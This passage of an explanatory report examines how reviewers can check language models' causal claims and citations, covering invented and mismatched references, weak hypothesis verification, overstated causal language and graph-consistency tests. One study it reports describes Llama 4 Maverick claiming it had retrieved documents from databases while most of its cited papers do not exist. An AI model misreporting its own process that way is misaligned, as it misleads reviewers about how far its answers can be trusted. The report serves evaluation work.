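Text matching can find the words the model used when it drew the arrow. The similarity search runs only after the arrow exists, so the passage it finds may not have influenced the model. The search also measures shared subject matter more than agreement. For example, "exercise did not improve sleep" has nearly the same words as the claim it contradicts and might well pass the threshold. A reviewer therefore needs to know which method found a passage.

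Saouda and colleagues argue that their graphs are small enough for an expert to check. On their main medical test, the four versions had between 333 and 1,583 variables, while rival systems had around 5,000 or more. But a reviewer has to check the arrows, and the smallest version had 978 of them and the largest had 17,104. At one minute per arrow, checking would take 16 hours for the smallest graph and 285 for the largest. Saouda and colleagues did not audit the arrows.

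*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, June 2026) attaches sources to news events as well as to the arrows between them. The system starts with a forecasting question whose answer is now known, such as whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users. Language models build a graph of the events that led to the outcome. Each event has a date and a list of source articles. Each arrow has its own supporting articles, an explanation, a strength and a confidence score, and one of seven labels, such as "causes", "prevents" or "correlates". A reviewer can take the "correlates" label as a warning that the evidence shows only an association, even though the graph draws it as an arrow.

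Human reviewers checked 492 of the events and accepted 68.3%. For 12.2%, the cited article did not support the description of the event. Another 5.5% had the wrong date, and the reviewers could not verify that 5.3% had happened as described. They left the remaining 8.7% unresolved. They did not check every arrow, and they could approve a real, well-sourced event even if the explanation of its impact was debatable. A graph can therefore have good sources for two events but poor evidence that one caused the other.

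Neither system attaches evidence to a *missing* arrow, so the links give no hint of an omitted confounder such as free time.

### Four questions about a citation

Suppose a language model generates the claim that exercise improves sleep, with a quoted sentence and a citation to Zuo and Yang's survey of young Chinese adults. The reviewer has four things to check.

| Question | How the citation could fail | Who can check |
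|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The model invented the paper. | Software, in most cases |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | The paper is real, but the sentence isn't in it. | Software with access to the full text |
| Does it support the claim? | The sentence is about exercise and mood, not sleep. | Someone who reads the passage |
| Does it show causation or only association? | People who exercise sleep better, but perhaps because they have more free time. | Someone who understands the study's design |

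Zuo and Yang's paper exists and describes an effect of exercise on sleep, so an accurate quotation from it would pass the first three checks. The quotation would still be weak evidence for the causal claim, because a survey does not rule out confounders such as free time.

Checking quotations is the easiest part to automate. In *GraphRAGProv* (2026), a language model has to supply quotations for each statement it adds to a graph, and the software searches for them in the source. If the software can't find a quotation, it prompts the model for a correction, and it never counts an unlocated quotation as exact evidence. This catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that the model has misinterpreted.

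### Seventeen medical hypotheses

Ahmed, Islam and colleagues checked all four things in a small study, *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (September 2026). They used 17 hypotheses from an earlier analysis of diabetic patients who kept returning to the emergency room, such as that poor circulation in the leg veins causes foot ulcers. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses true and six false. The researchers asked eight models whether the scientific literature supported each hypothesis. A model that answered yes also had to give three papers, each with a link, the exact abstract and a supporting quotation. Two people labelled all the responses, producing 1,067 annotations.

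The models were Mistral, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Most apparently worked from memory, since five answered no when the researchers asked whether they had retrieved any documents. Such answers are unreliable, though. Llama 4 Maverick answered that it had retrieved documents from several databases, but only six of the 42 papers it cited exist.

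Seven of the eight models accepted all 11 true hypotheses, and GPT-4o accepted only about half of them. All eight had trouble with the false ones. Specificity, the share of false claims that a checker correctly rejects, ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which means that the models rejected between one and three of the six. For a model that accepts every true hypothesis, the results at each end of the range are:

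| | Specificity 0.50 | Specificity 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses accepted | 11 | 11 |
| False hypotheses accepted | 3 | 5 |
| All hypotheses accepted | 14 | 16 |
| Share of accepted hypotheses that are true | 79% | 69% |

Five of the eight models accepted 16 of the 17 hypotheses and had a specificity of 0.17. Because 11 of the hypotheses are true, a checker that accepted all 17 would be right 65% of the time. A yes from one of these five models therefore gives a reviewer almost no evidence that a hypothesis is true.

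The same models would do much worse on a list with fewer true claims. Suppose only 10 of 100 claims are true. A model that accepted all 10 and had a specificity of 0.17 would also accept about 75 of the 90 false ones, so only 12% of the claims it accepted would be true. With a specificity of 0.50, the figure would be 18%. Large causal graphs are more like this list, because true arrows are rare in them.

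These specificity figures are rough because there were only six false hypotheses, so one different answer changes the result by 0.17. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to say yes, because it included an instruction to imagine that they were trying to provide evidence *for* the hypothesis. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to "find studies showing that exercise improves sleep" makes the same mistake.

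The models' citations were worse than their verdicts. The eight models cited 369 papers, of which 103 exist and 67 support the hypothesis. Only nine came with a genuine supporting quotation, seven of them from GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of real papers, at 58% (28 of 48), while none of the 46 papers Mistral cited exist. Llama 4 Maverick got the most verdicts right, 14 out of 17, but cited only one paper that supports its hypothesis, so a reviewer can't infer from a correct verdict that the citations are sound.

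GPT-4o's figures are inconsistent. Its scores imply that it accepted about nine hypotheses, which should have produced 27 papers, not the reported 46.

Only seven of the real papers failed because they reported just an association. This low count is not very reassuring, because the annotators considered this question only for papers that exist, and most of the citations had already failed by then.

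Some of the rejections were well reasoned. One hypothesis linked high levels of fat in the blood to vaccination. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was that the two may occur together because of age, other illnesses and how often people use health care. A reviewer can check an explanation like this because it includes the possible confounders.

### What changes when models can search

Models with web search invent far fewer sources than the models in that study did. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined 53,090 web addresses cited by ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed.

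In a second test, on questions from 32 fields, medicine had one of the highest shares of dead links. In medicine, 17.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dead, compared with 7.1% from GPT-5.1 and 5.3% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Rao and colleagues gave these three models a tool for checking links, fewer than 1% of the links in their final answers were dead. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

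Asking for fewer sources may also help. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of cardiology searches, found that no tool invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were invented, all after the eleventh item. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also found invented references, at rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

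Newer models more often link to the wrong paper than invent one. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a study by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on. The reviews contained 8,050 references, and there were problems with 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pure inventions made up 0.6% of the errors. In 77%, the reference had a valid number from PubMed, a database of medical papers, but the number belonged to a different article. A reviewer would catch these mismatches by comparing the titles, but not by only checking that the link opens.

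Software can do this comparison too. Shin and colleagues tested a language-model checker on 270 references that experts had already judged. It found 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208.

People also make mistakes with references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who estimate that about one in four references in medical journals contains an error. GPT-5.5's 11.5% may therefore be no worse than the human rate, although the two figures may cover different kinds of error.

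None of these studies tested whether models with search reject more false causal hypotheses. Better references would not necessarily raise specificity, because a model that searches for support can often find a real paper that seems to provide it.

### Relevant pages that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues' results show how much a reviewer can miss by checking only that a page exists and is on topic.

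| Model | Links that work | Pages on the right subject | Claims the page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

When Onweller and colleagues let models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. A long report with hundreds of citations may therefore need more checking per claim than a short answer.

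The scoring was strict, so the true rates of support may be higher. A language model judged whether each page supported the claim, and had to count uncertain cases as unsupported. The test also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

Citations may not show where a claim came from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the cited pages support most of the claims that the search results support. Others are supported only by pages that the agent found but did not cite, and some claims have no support in any page it found. A reviewer who finds no evidence for a claim in the cited source therefore can't conclude that the claim is false.

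Readers may trust an answer too easily because it has citations. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites research in which more citations made an answer seem more credible, whether or not they supported it.

### When the source itself overstates the evidence

A model can quote a paper accurately and still mislead the reviewer, because many papers describe associations in causal language. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues measured how common this is in the social sciences in an August 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* reports that 46% of the articles in the study used causal language.

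According to the news site Silicon Canals, the researchers collected 194,631 articles that relied only on cross-sectional data, meaning data from a single point in time with no random assignment. They trained a classifier to detect causal language about an article's own results in its title or abstract. The share of articles with such language was about 20% from 1980 to 2000 and rose to more than 60% by 2024.

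The 46% depends on automatic labels, which missed some causal language when compared with human experts' labels, so the true share may be slightly higher. But when two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious journals, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the others may have had better grounds for their causal claims.

Causal language was not less common in higher-ranked journals. It appeared in 54.4% of abstracts in journals above the median rank and 43.3% of those below it. Reading the whole paper may not help a reviewer much either. The researchers compared abstracts with full texts for 100 articles, including 25 whose title or abstract made an unhedged causal claim. All 25 had a matching claim somewhere in the full text, so a reviewer who looked there for support would have found the claim repeated.

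A large observational study of nurses linked oestrogen therapy after menopause to a lower risk of heart disease. Randomised trials later found the opposite, with benefits only for younger women. Before those trials, a model could have correctly cited the nurses' study for the claim that oestrogen protects the heart, and a reviewer who checked the citation would have found nothing wrong.

Isch, Dörr and colleagues also tested whether warnings help. They gave each of 1,105 American graduates one of 28 real abstracts and asked most of them to summarise what the study showed. Some read the original abstract. Others read it with a note that the study could not establish causation by itself, read it with both that note and critical feedback labelled as coming from AI, or read a version rewritten without causal language. GPT-4.1 summarised the same material. The table shows the share of summaries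 that made a causal claim.

| Material | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original with note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with note and feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten abstract | 49.6% | 89.8% |

Rewriting the abstract significantly reduced how often people wrote causal summaries, but the note alone did not. GPT-4.1 responded much more to the note than to the rewriting. These results suggest that a tool for human reviewers should remove unjustified causal wording from its summaries and also warn about the study's design. The experiments had different aims, so they don't show whether people or models are better readers.

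The researchers also asked people whether changing the first variable would change the second. None of the three changes, including the rewriting, made a significant difference to the answers.

The prompt makes a large difference to how causal a model's summary is. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level made every model's summaries more causal than the abstracts, and so did asking about real-world significance. Both are natural requests for a reviewer without scientific training. Asking for caution lowered the average rate of unhedged causal claims to 5.0%, although it did not help with GPT-4.1. Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract made no detectable difference.

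*Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania page about the group's research, adds that models may describe the same paper differently depending on the user's beliefs. A reviewer who expects exercise to help could therefore get a more confident summary than a sceptic would.

Causal wording can also mislead software that extracts arrows from text. *An Interaction Language Model* (2026) describes a system that keeps the three most informative paragraphs for each arrow for reviewers to read. Its backup method, which looks for phrases such as "leads to", gives a confidence of 0.65 to sentences with explicit causal language and 0.55 to the rest. On the articles that Isch, Dörr and colleagues studied, this rule would often give overstated claims the higher confidence.

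Labelling each arrow by the kind of study behind it would be safer. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026) does something similar for heart disease. Its labels show whether a statement comes from a clinical guideline or a validated causal link, how strong the evidence is and which database it came from. For exercise and sleep, a reviewer could see which arrows to question first from labels such as "randomised trial" and "survey at one point in time".

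### Do reviewers use the links?

Links to evidence can make people more cautious without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a model's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. The second feature could help reviewers notice missing confounders, if one of the papers mentions them.

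In the experiment, 26 researchers edited text written by a language model, using both PaperTrail and an ordinary interface with citations. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but did not change its text significantly more. The experiment measured reliance by how much of the text they changed rather than how many errors they corrected, so a few well-chosen corrections would have barely affected the measure. Participants liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the interface cluttered, especially when they had limited time.

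Martin-Boyle and colleagues also cite a more encouraging result. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the 2025 study of one-sided explanations, found that sources people could check reduced their reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. Neither study asked people to judge causal arrows, which requires assessing the cited study's design as well as its wording.

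## Can a set of claims be caught contradicting itself?

A reviewer can often catch a model's causal claims contradicting each other without knowing which of them are true. A contradiction proves that at least one claim is wrong, but usually doesn't show which one. Claims that don't contradict each other can still be false. For example, if the truth is exercise → sleep → mood and a model answers mood → sleep → exercise, both of its arrows are backwards but consistent with each other.

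### Loops and reversed questions

The simplest check is for loops. Software removes a variable that has no arrows pointing to it, along with that variable's own arrows, and repeats. If it can remove every variable this way, the graph has no loops, and the order of removal is a causal order. If it can't, every remaining variable has an arrow pointing to it, so there must be a loop among them. With exercise → sleep → mood → exercise, the software can't remove any of the variables.

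One wrong arrow can complete many loops, so the number of loops is a poor estimate of the number of errors. The more than 10,000 loops in GPT-4's answers about the Child graph could come from far fewer wrong arrows. A loop may also describe real feedback, in which case the solution is to use a separate variable for each day rather than delete an arrow.

Asking a model whether an effect also causes its cause can reveal a loop between two variables. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, 276 cause-effect pairs from online discussions of climate change. The models wrote chains of intermediate steps between each cause and effect. The researchers split the chains into 83,688 links and asked each model about its own links. The models confirmed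 most of them, but also answered yes about half the time when asked whether the effect causes the cause.

Some of these double yeses are correct because two things can cause each other. Warming melts ice, and the darker surface underneath absorbs more heat, which causes more warming. A stricter test is to reword the question without changing its meaning. "Does exercise cause better sleep?" and "Is better sleep caused by exercise?" must have the same answer. Allein and colleagues measured disagreement between the two wordings on scales from 0 to 1, and found values between 0.09 and 0.24 for links in their original direction and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed links. A reviewer can run this test by hand on any important claim.

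It is less clear whether links that fail these tests are more often wrong. Ten students judged 36 of o1's chains, half of which the models had mostly passed and half mostly failed. A chain passed if a model's answer was yes for every link in the forward direction and no for every link in reverse. The students' majority verdict differed from the models' on half of the chains, the rate expected by chance. But the students also barely agreed with each other, so they were not a reliable standard.

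### Effects that don't add up

Numbers can reveal contradictions that arrows alone don't. Suppose a model estimates that exercise has an effect of 0.6 on sleep and that sleep has an effect of 0.5 on mood. An effect of 0.6 means that raising exercise by one standard deviation raises sleep by 0.6 standard deviations. If effects are linear and sleep is the only route from exercise to mood, the total effect of exercise on mood has to be

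0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

If the model also estimates a total effect of 0.5, its claims contradict each other. A reviewer can't tell from the contradiction which number is wrong, or whether the mistake is the word "only".

Without the word "only", the contradiction disappears. The three numbers fit together if exercise also has a direct effect of 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.2 on mood. In *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, Erik Jahn and Dominik Janzing prove that any complete list of linear effects between pairs of variables fits exactly one full model, as long as all the effects follow one causal order. They therefore use correlations from existing data to test whether that model is plausible.

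In the example, exercise affects sleep by 0.6 and mood directly by 0.2, so it is a common cause of the two. That alone should give sleep and mood a correlation of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Adding sleep's own effect of 0.5 on mood gives an expected correlation of 0.62. If the observed correlation is only 0.50, some hidden confounder must be lowering it by exactly the 0.12 that exercise adds, which would be a suspicious coincidence.

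The compatibility score measures such coincidences. For each pair of variables, it compares two amounts of unexplained correlation:

score = Σ [(unexplained by the pair's own effect)² − (unexplained by the full model)²]

The sum runs over all pairs. The full model can also explain correlation through common causes on the list, so it should normally leave less unexplained, making the score positive. This is the method's main assumption. Jahn and Janzing prove that it holds on average for randomly generated linear models whose effects are independent of each other and equally likely to be positive or negative.

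Only sleep and mood contribute to the score in this example, because exercise comes first in the causal order and so has no causes on the list.

| Observed correlation of sleep and mood | Unexplained by sleep's effect | Unexplained by the full model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.12 | 0 | +0.0144 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.0144 |

A negative score is evidence against the set, although it doesn't identify the wrong claim. A positive score is very little evidence for the set, because the check can miss an omitted confounder. For example, if free time affects both sleep and mood and raises their correlation to 0.8, the score stays positive.

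The score is well suited to catching a model that mistakes correlations for effects. If each stated effect equals the observed correlation, no pair has any unexplained correlation of its own, so the score can't be above zero.

Jahn and Janzing first tested the score on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. Most sets of true effects scored above zero, and the share fell steadily as the researchers added larger errors. The score separated good sets from bad ones best when there were many variables with many arrows between them. Fewer than 100 data points were enough to get the sign right more than 90% of the time.

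They then had ten models, mostly open-weight ones from 2025, estimate effects for the seven variables mentioned earlier, such as literacy and life expectancy, and scored the estimates. Each model saw the variables' correlations, based on data from 179 countries. More capable models tended to score higher. Many models scored below zero on average, while effects drawn at random scored above zero. Some models may have stayed too close to the correlations in the prompt.

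The ranking of models may depend on the choice of variables. In the January 2026 draft of *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, which used five variables, a small Gemma model got the highest score.

### Contradictions between yes-or-no answers

Jahn and Janzing also have a score for claims without numbers, which needs no data at all. For each pair, the model answers whether one variable affects the other, directly or indirectly, and whether the two have a confounder. The answers should follow three rules:

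- There are no loops.
- If exercise affects sleep and sleep affects mood, then exercise affects mood.
- If the arrows give two variables a common cause, the model also reports a confounder for that pair.

The incompatibility score is the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the whole set to follow the rules. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large sets, so the software uses a shortcut that may overestimate it.

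The confounder rule is too strict. In the running example, if exercise affects mood only through sleep, the correct answers are exercise → sleep, sleep → mood and exercise → mood, with no confounders. Exercise has arrows to both sleep and mood, so the rule requires a confounder for sleep and mood. But exercise has no separate route to mood, so it doesn't confound them. A correct set of answers therefore gets a score of 1 instead of 0. Jahn and Janzing present the rules as an exact test, but they overlook this case in their proof.

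The prompt's wording can also create false alarms. It instructs models to report a confounder only if most of the correlation comes from something other than the pair's own effect. In the earlier example, exercise accounts for only 0.12 of the 0.62 correlation between sleep and mood, so a model that follows the instruction reports no confounder, which the rule counts as a contradiction. A reviewer should therefore look at the individual violations before rejecting a set because of its score.

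Vague answers pass the test most easily. A model that answers "yes, and there's probably a confounder" to every question will rarely contradict itself, but it gives the reviewer almost no information. Each of the ten models answered the full set of questions ten times, and only one of the resulting 100 graphs scored 0. That graph included every possible link, so its only possible contradiction was a loop. Among graphs with at most two thirds of the possible links, the best score was 4, from a version of Claude Opus.

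### Deciding which claims to drop

When claims conflict, a reviewer needs to know which to give up and why. Causal Assumption-Based Argumentation (Causal ABA) handles this by treating each possible arrow as an assumption that other assumptions can defeat. Zihao Li and Fabrizio Russo combine Causal ABA with a language model in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*.

One assumption attacks another if accepting it, together with the rules, implies that the other is false. The rules ban loops, so if exercise → sleep and sleep → mood are both in the set, together they attack mood → exercise, which would complete a loop. The software looks for a set whose members don't attack each other but do attack every assumption left out. Each such set corresponds to a causal graph without loops.

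A reviewer who wonders why the graph has no arrow from mood to exercise can trace the omission to two other arrows that would form a loop with it. If the reviewer is sure that mood affects exercise, at least one of those two arrows must be removed, unless the loop is real feedback.

Causal ABA also uses findings from data about which variables are independent. Li and Russo give an example in which education and race both affect occupation, and occupation and education affect income. The data yield 23 findings, including a correct one that education and race are independent and a wrong one that they are independent among people with the same occupation. Both could be true only if education and race had no connection to the other variables, which contradicts many of the other findings. No set of claims is consistent with all 23 findings, so the software drops the least credible findings until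 a consistent set exists. In this example, it recovers the correct graph.

Li and Russo then add a language model's claims. The model receives only the variables' names and descriptions, and lists arrows that the graph must or must not contain. It does this five times, and the software keeps only the claims that appear in all five lists.

They tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 54 graphs. Each had a random structure and variables taken from a database of causal claims on the web, so the model is unlikely to have seen a whole graph before. The table gives the average F1 for the arrows.

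| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Data and argumentation | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Data and model's claims | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Data, model's claims and argumentation | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Language model alone | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The model's claims helped most on the smallest graphs. Once they were included, argumentation raised F1 by at most 0.03 and slightly reduced it on the largest graphs. The main advantage of argumentation is therefore that a reviewer can trace the decisions, though Li and Russo didn't test whether reviewers can follow them. The results also benefit from unusually good descriptions of the variables, because a language model that had seen the true graph wrote them.

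The current software makes the model's own claims harder to reject than the general method does. It treats a claim that appears in all five lists as a fact, which no assumption can attack. The data can block a required arrow only by ruling out any direct link between its two variables. In other conflicts, the software keeps the model's claim and drops findings from the data. When the model's claims were poor and the findings good, adding the claims lowered F1 by 0.12 on average. When the software drops a finding, a reviewer should therefore first check whether one of the model's claims is the cause.

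### Checking a formula against a graph

Some causal claims come as formulas, such as "to find the effect of exercise on sleep, compare people with the same amount of free time". Whether a formula is right depends on the causal graph, and Pearl's do-calculus provides three rules for working this out. Each rule allows one change to a formula if two sets of variables, Y and Z, are independent given X and W in an altered copy of the graph:

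- **Drop an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y and Z are independent after deleting the arrows into X.
- **Replace an action with an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if Y and Z are independent after deleting the arrows into X and out of Z.
- **Drop an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y and Z are independent after deleting the arrows into X and into those members of Z that don't affect W.

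Any of X, Z and W can contain several variables, and X and W can be empty. The graph exercise → sleep → mood illustrates the rules. Once someone's sleep is known, their exercise gives no more information about their mood. People who are made to exercise have the same distribution of moods as people who are observed to exercise, because nothing confounds exercise and mood. Changing people's mood does not affect their exercise.

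If free time affects both exercise and sleep, observing exercise is no longer the same as making people exercise. The rules then lead to the adjustment formula used at the start of this report. With S for sleep, E for exercise and F for free time:

1. P(S | do(E)) = Σ P(S | do(E), F) × P(F | do(E)), by ordinary probability.
2. P(S | do(E), F) = P(S | E, F), because exercise and sleep have no other common cause.
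3. P(F | do(E)) = P(F), because exercise doesn't affect free time.

The result is Σ P(S | E, F) × P(F), summed over the levels of free time.

Software can search for such steps. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DoVerifier, a program that starts from one formula and applies every permitted rule, then every permitted rule to each result, until it reaches a second formula or a limit of 20 steps. DoVerifier was used to mark four small, older models' answers to CLadder questions. Mistral-7B's formulas exactly matched the answer key 58% of the time, but DoVerifier found that 94% were equivalent to it. For the other three models, the share counted as correct rose by 2 to 16 percentage points.

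That test needed an answer key, but he and his colleagues also tried a version that doesn't. It compares a model's formula with the model's own graph and warns the model about problems such as holding a mediator constant. After one round of warnings, accuracy rose from 73% to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84% to 87% for Gemma-7B. Some of the gain may come from asking the model again, which the experiment did not control for.

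The software's verdict is reliable only if the graph is correct. Suppose a model's graph leaves out free time. The rules then allow the model to replace do(exercise) with exercise, and because every step is valid, the software approves P(sleeps well | exercises) as the answer. In the invented example with 200 people, that gives 62% instead of the correct 50%.

A failed search doesn't prove that a formula is wrong either, because the proof might need more than 20 steps. In *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions*, Freni, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) consider a broad class of formulas that includes sums like the one above. They show that a search with no step limit will eventually confirm any formula that the rules can produce, but may run forever on one they can't.

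They propose looking for a counterexample instead. Their software generates numerical models that fit the graph and compares the formula's answer with the true effect in each. One clear mismatch is enough to reject the formula. In one of their examples, a treatment affects an outcome through a mediator, and both treatment and outcome affect a fourth variable. Raising the treatment by 1 raises the outcome by 1 on average, but a formula that wrongly adjusts for the fourth variable gives a fall of one third.

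Freni and colleagues prove that, for many standard families of probability distributions, a wrong formula will give the wrong number on a random model from the family with probability 1. A formula that passes this test could still fail for distributions outside the family. A reviewer may also find a counterexample easier to follow than a proof, because it is a concrete case in which the formula gives the wrong number.

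### Does it help if the model keeps giving the same answer?

Repeated agreement by one model is weak evidence that a claim is correct, because repetition removes only random errors. Suppose a model makes one mistake in 20% of its runs and another in 90%. If the runs are independent, the first mistake will appear in all five runs only 0.03% of the time, but the second will appear in all five 59% of the time. A rule that keeps only unanimous claims, like Li and Russo's, would nearly always remove the first and usually keep the second. Repeated runs also can't reveal a factor that the model always leaves out, such as free time.

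Taking the most common answer can also fail when a question has several right answers. Suppose free time affects exercise directly and affects sleep by reducing stress. A researcher estimating the effect of exercise on sleep can then adjust for free time, stress or both. If a model is asked ten times what to adjust for and answers "free time" twice, "stress" twice, "both" twice and "nothing" four times, six of its answers are right, but the most common one is wrong. More runs at the same rates would make the wrong answer more likely to be the most common.

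Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) found in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* that a model's most common answer is often wrong even when the model also gives a right one. They had eight versions of small and medium-sized models answer 126 questions from CLEAR that can have more than one right answer, usually eight times each. Of the 576 sets of answers that contained at least one right answer, 226 (39%) had a wrong answer as the most common.

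Their alternative, CALVER, checks each answer against the causal graph instead of counting how often it appears. The model must set out its reasoning in six parts: the graph, the question, the strategy, a record of the steps, the result and the final answer. Software checks each part, for example by testing whether the proposed adjustment removes the confounding, and picks the answer that passes the most checks. A reviewer could use the same checks to see where an answer went wrong.

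In a comparison on identical sets of answers, CALVER chose a right answer 42% of the time, while voting did so about 31% of the time. A language model acting as judge did no better than voting, even when the judge was a much larger model. With one of the models, increasing the number of answers from 16 to 32 raised CALVER's accuracy from 52% to 58%, while voting stayed at about 32%.

Vaidya and colleagues also adapted DoVerifier to work without an answer key. This version selects the first of a model's formulas that it can prove from the graph. Its accuracy on 240 questions was 80%, compared with 50% for the model's first answer.

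In these comparisons, CALVER had the correct graph. When models had to build their own graphs from realistic stories, only 34% of the graphs were completely correct. CALVER still chose a right answer 51% of the time, compared with 33% for voting. Many errors in a graph don't affect the answer to a particular question, but a single missing arrow from a confounder can reverse the verdict.

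## How much can data confirm or refute?

Data can refute a causal graph, but they can't show that it is the only graph that fits. Graphs with different arrows often make the same predictions about observational data, and a hidden confounder can make a correct graph fail a test or an incorrect one pass. Experiments can settle some of these questions.

### Testing the chain

A graph makes testable predictions by leaving out arrows. The chain exercise → sleep → mood has no arrow from exercise to mood, so exercise and mood should be unrelated among people who sleep equally well (a conditional independence).

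Suppose a survey of 500 people shows a correlation of 0.6 between exercise and sleep, and 0.5 between sleep and mood. If the relationships are linear and form a chain from exercise to sleep to mood, the correlation between exercise and mood should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but in the survey it is 0.50.

The partial correlation measures what the chain fails to explain. It is the correlation between exercise and mood after removing the part of each that sleep predicts:

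partial correlation = (0.50 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.29

The chain predicts zero. With 500 people, an estimate of 0.29 is more than six standard errors from zero, so the data reject the chain. With 30 people, it would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, too few to reject the chain. A graph can therefore pass the test simply because the study was small.

Rejecting the chain doesn't show what is wrong with it. Exercise may affect mood directly, or free time may affect both. The chain could still be true if the survey measured sleep badly. Suppose 60% of the variation in the sleep scores reflects real differences in sleep and the rest is random error. A true chain with measured correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 would then produce a correlation of 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.50 between exercise and mood, as the survey found. Before adding an arrow from exercise to mood, a reviewer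 should check how the study measured sleep.

### Graphs that observational data can't tell apart

If the survey had found a correlation of 0.30, the data would have fitted the chain and two other graphs equally well.

| Graph | Correlation of exercise and mood | Partial correlation given sleep | Does exercise affect mood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exercise → sleep → mood | 0.30 | 0 | Yes |
| mood → sleep → exercise | 0.30 | 0 | No |
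| exercise ← sleep → mood | 0.30 | 0 | No |
| exercise → sleep ← mood | 0 | −0.43 | No |

The chain, the reversed chain and the graph with sleep as a common cause belong to the same equivalence class because they imply the same conditional independences, so a larger survey would not help to choose between them. But a doctor who recommends exercise for low mood would be right under only one of them.

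Data can rule out the graph in which exercise and mood both affect sleep. In that graph, exercise and mood are unrelated overall but become related among people who sleep equally well. If both improve sleep, someone who sleeps well without exercising is probably in a good mood.

In general, two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and if arrows from two unconnected variables meet at the same places in both. Some algorithms can find the directions of more arrows by making extra assumptions, for example that relationships are linear and that the unexplained part of each variable doesn't follow a normal distribution. Those directions are only as reliable as the assumptions. Timing is often a simpler guide, since Tuesday's mood can't affect Monday's exercise.

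### What hidden confounders do to the test

The effect of a hidden confounder depends on which variables it affects. Suppose free time is missing from the survey.

| Free time affects | Result of testing the chain |
|---|---|
| Exercise and sleep | The chain passes, even if exercise has no effect on sleep |
| Sleep and mood | The chain fails, even if exercise affects mood only through sleep |
| Exercise and mood | The chain fails, even if exercise affects mood only through sleep |

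A false pass is harder to notice than a false failure. In the invented example with 200 people, exercise had no effect on sleep, but free time made it look as if exercise did. If sleep then affects mood, exercise and mood are still independent given sleep, so the data agree with the chain from exercise to sleep to mood even though its first arrow is wrong.

A hidden confounder can also hide a real effect. Suppose exercise improves mood directly, but stress lowers mood and makes people exercise more. If the two influences are equally strong, the partial correlation between exercise and mood is zero, and a causal graph with no arrow from exercise to mood looks correct.

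### How many failed predictions are too many?

A count of failed tests means little by itself, because a large graph can imply hundreds of independences to test, and some will fail even if the graph is correct. At the usual 5% threshold, about five in every 100 true independences would fail by chance. The number is often higher in practice, because of hidden confounders and because the tests' actual error rate can exceed the threshold.

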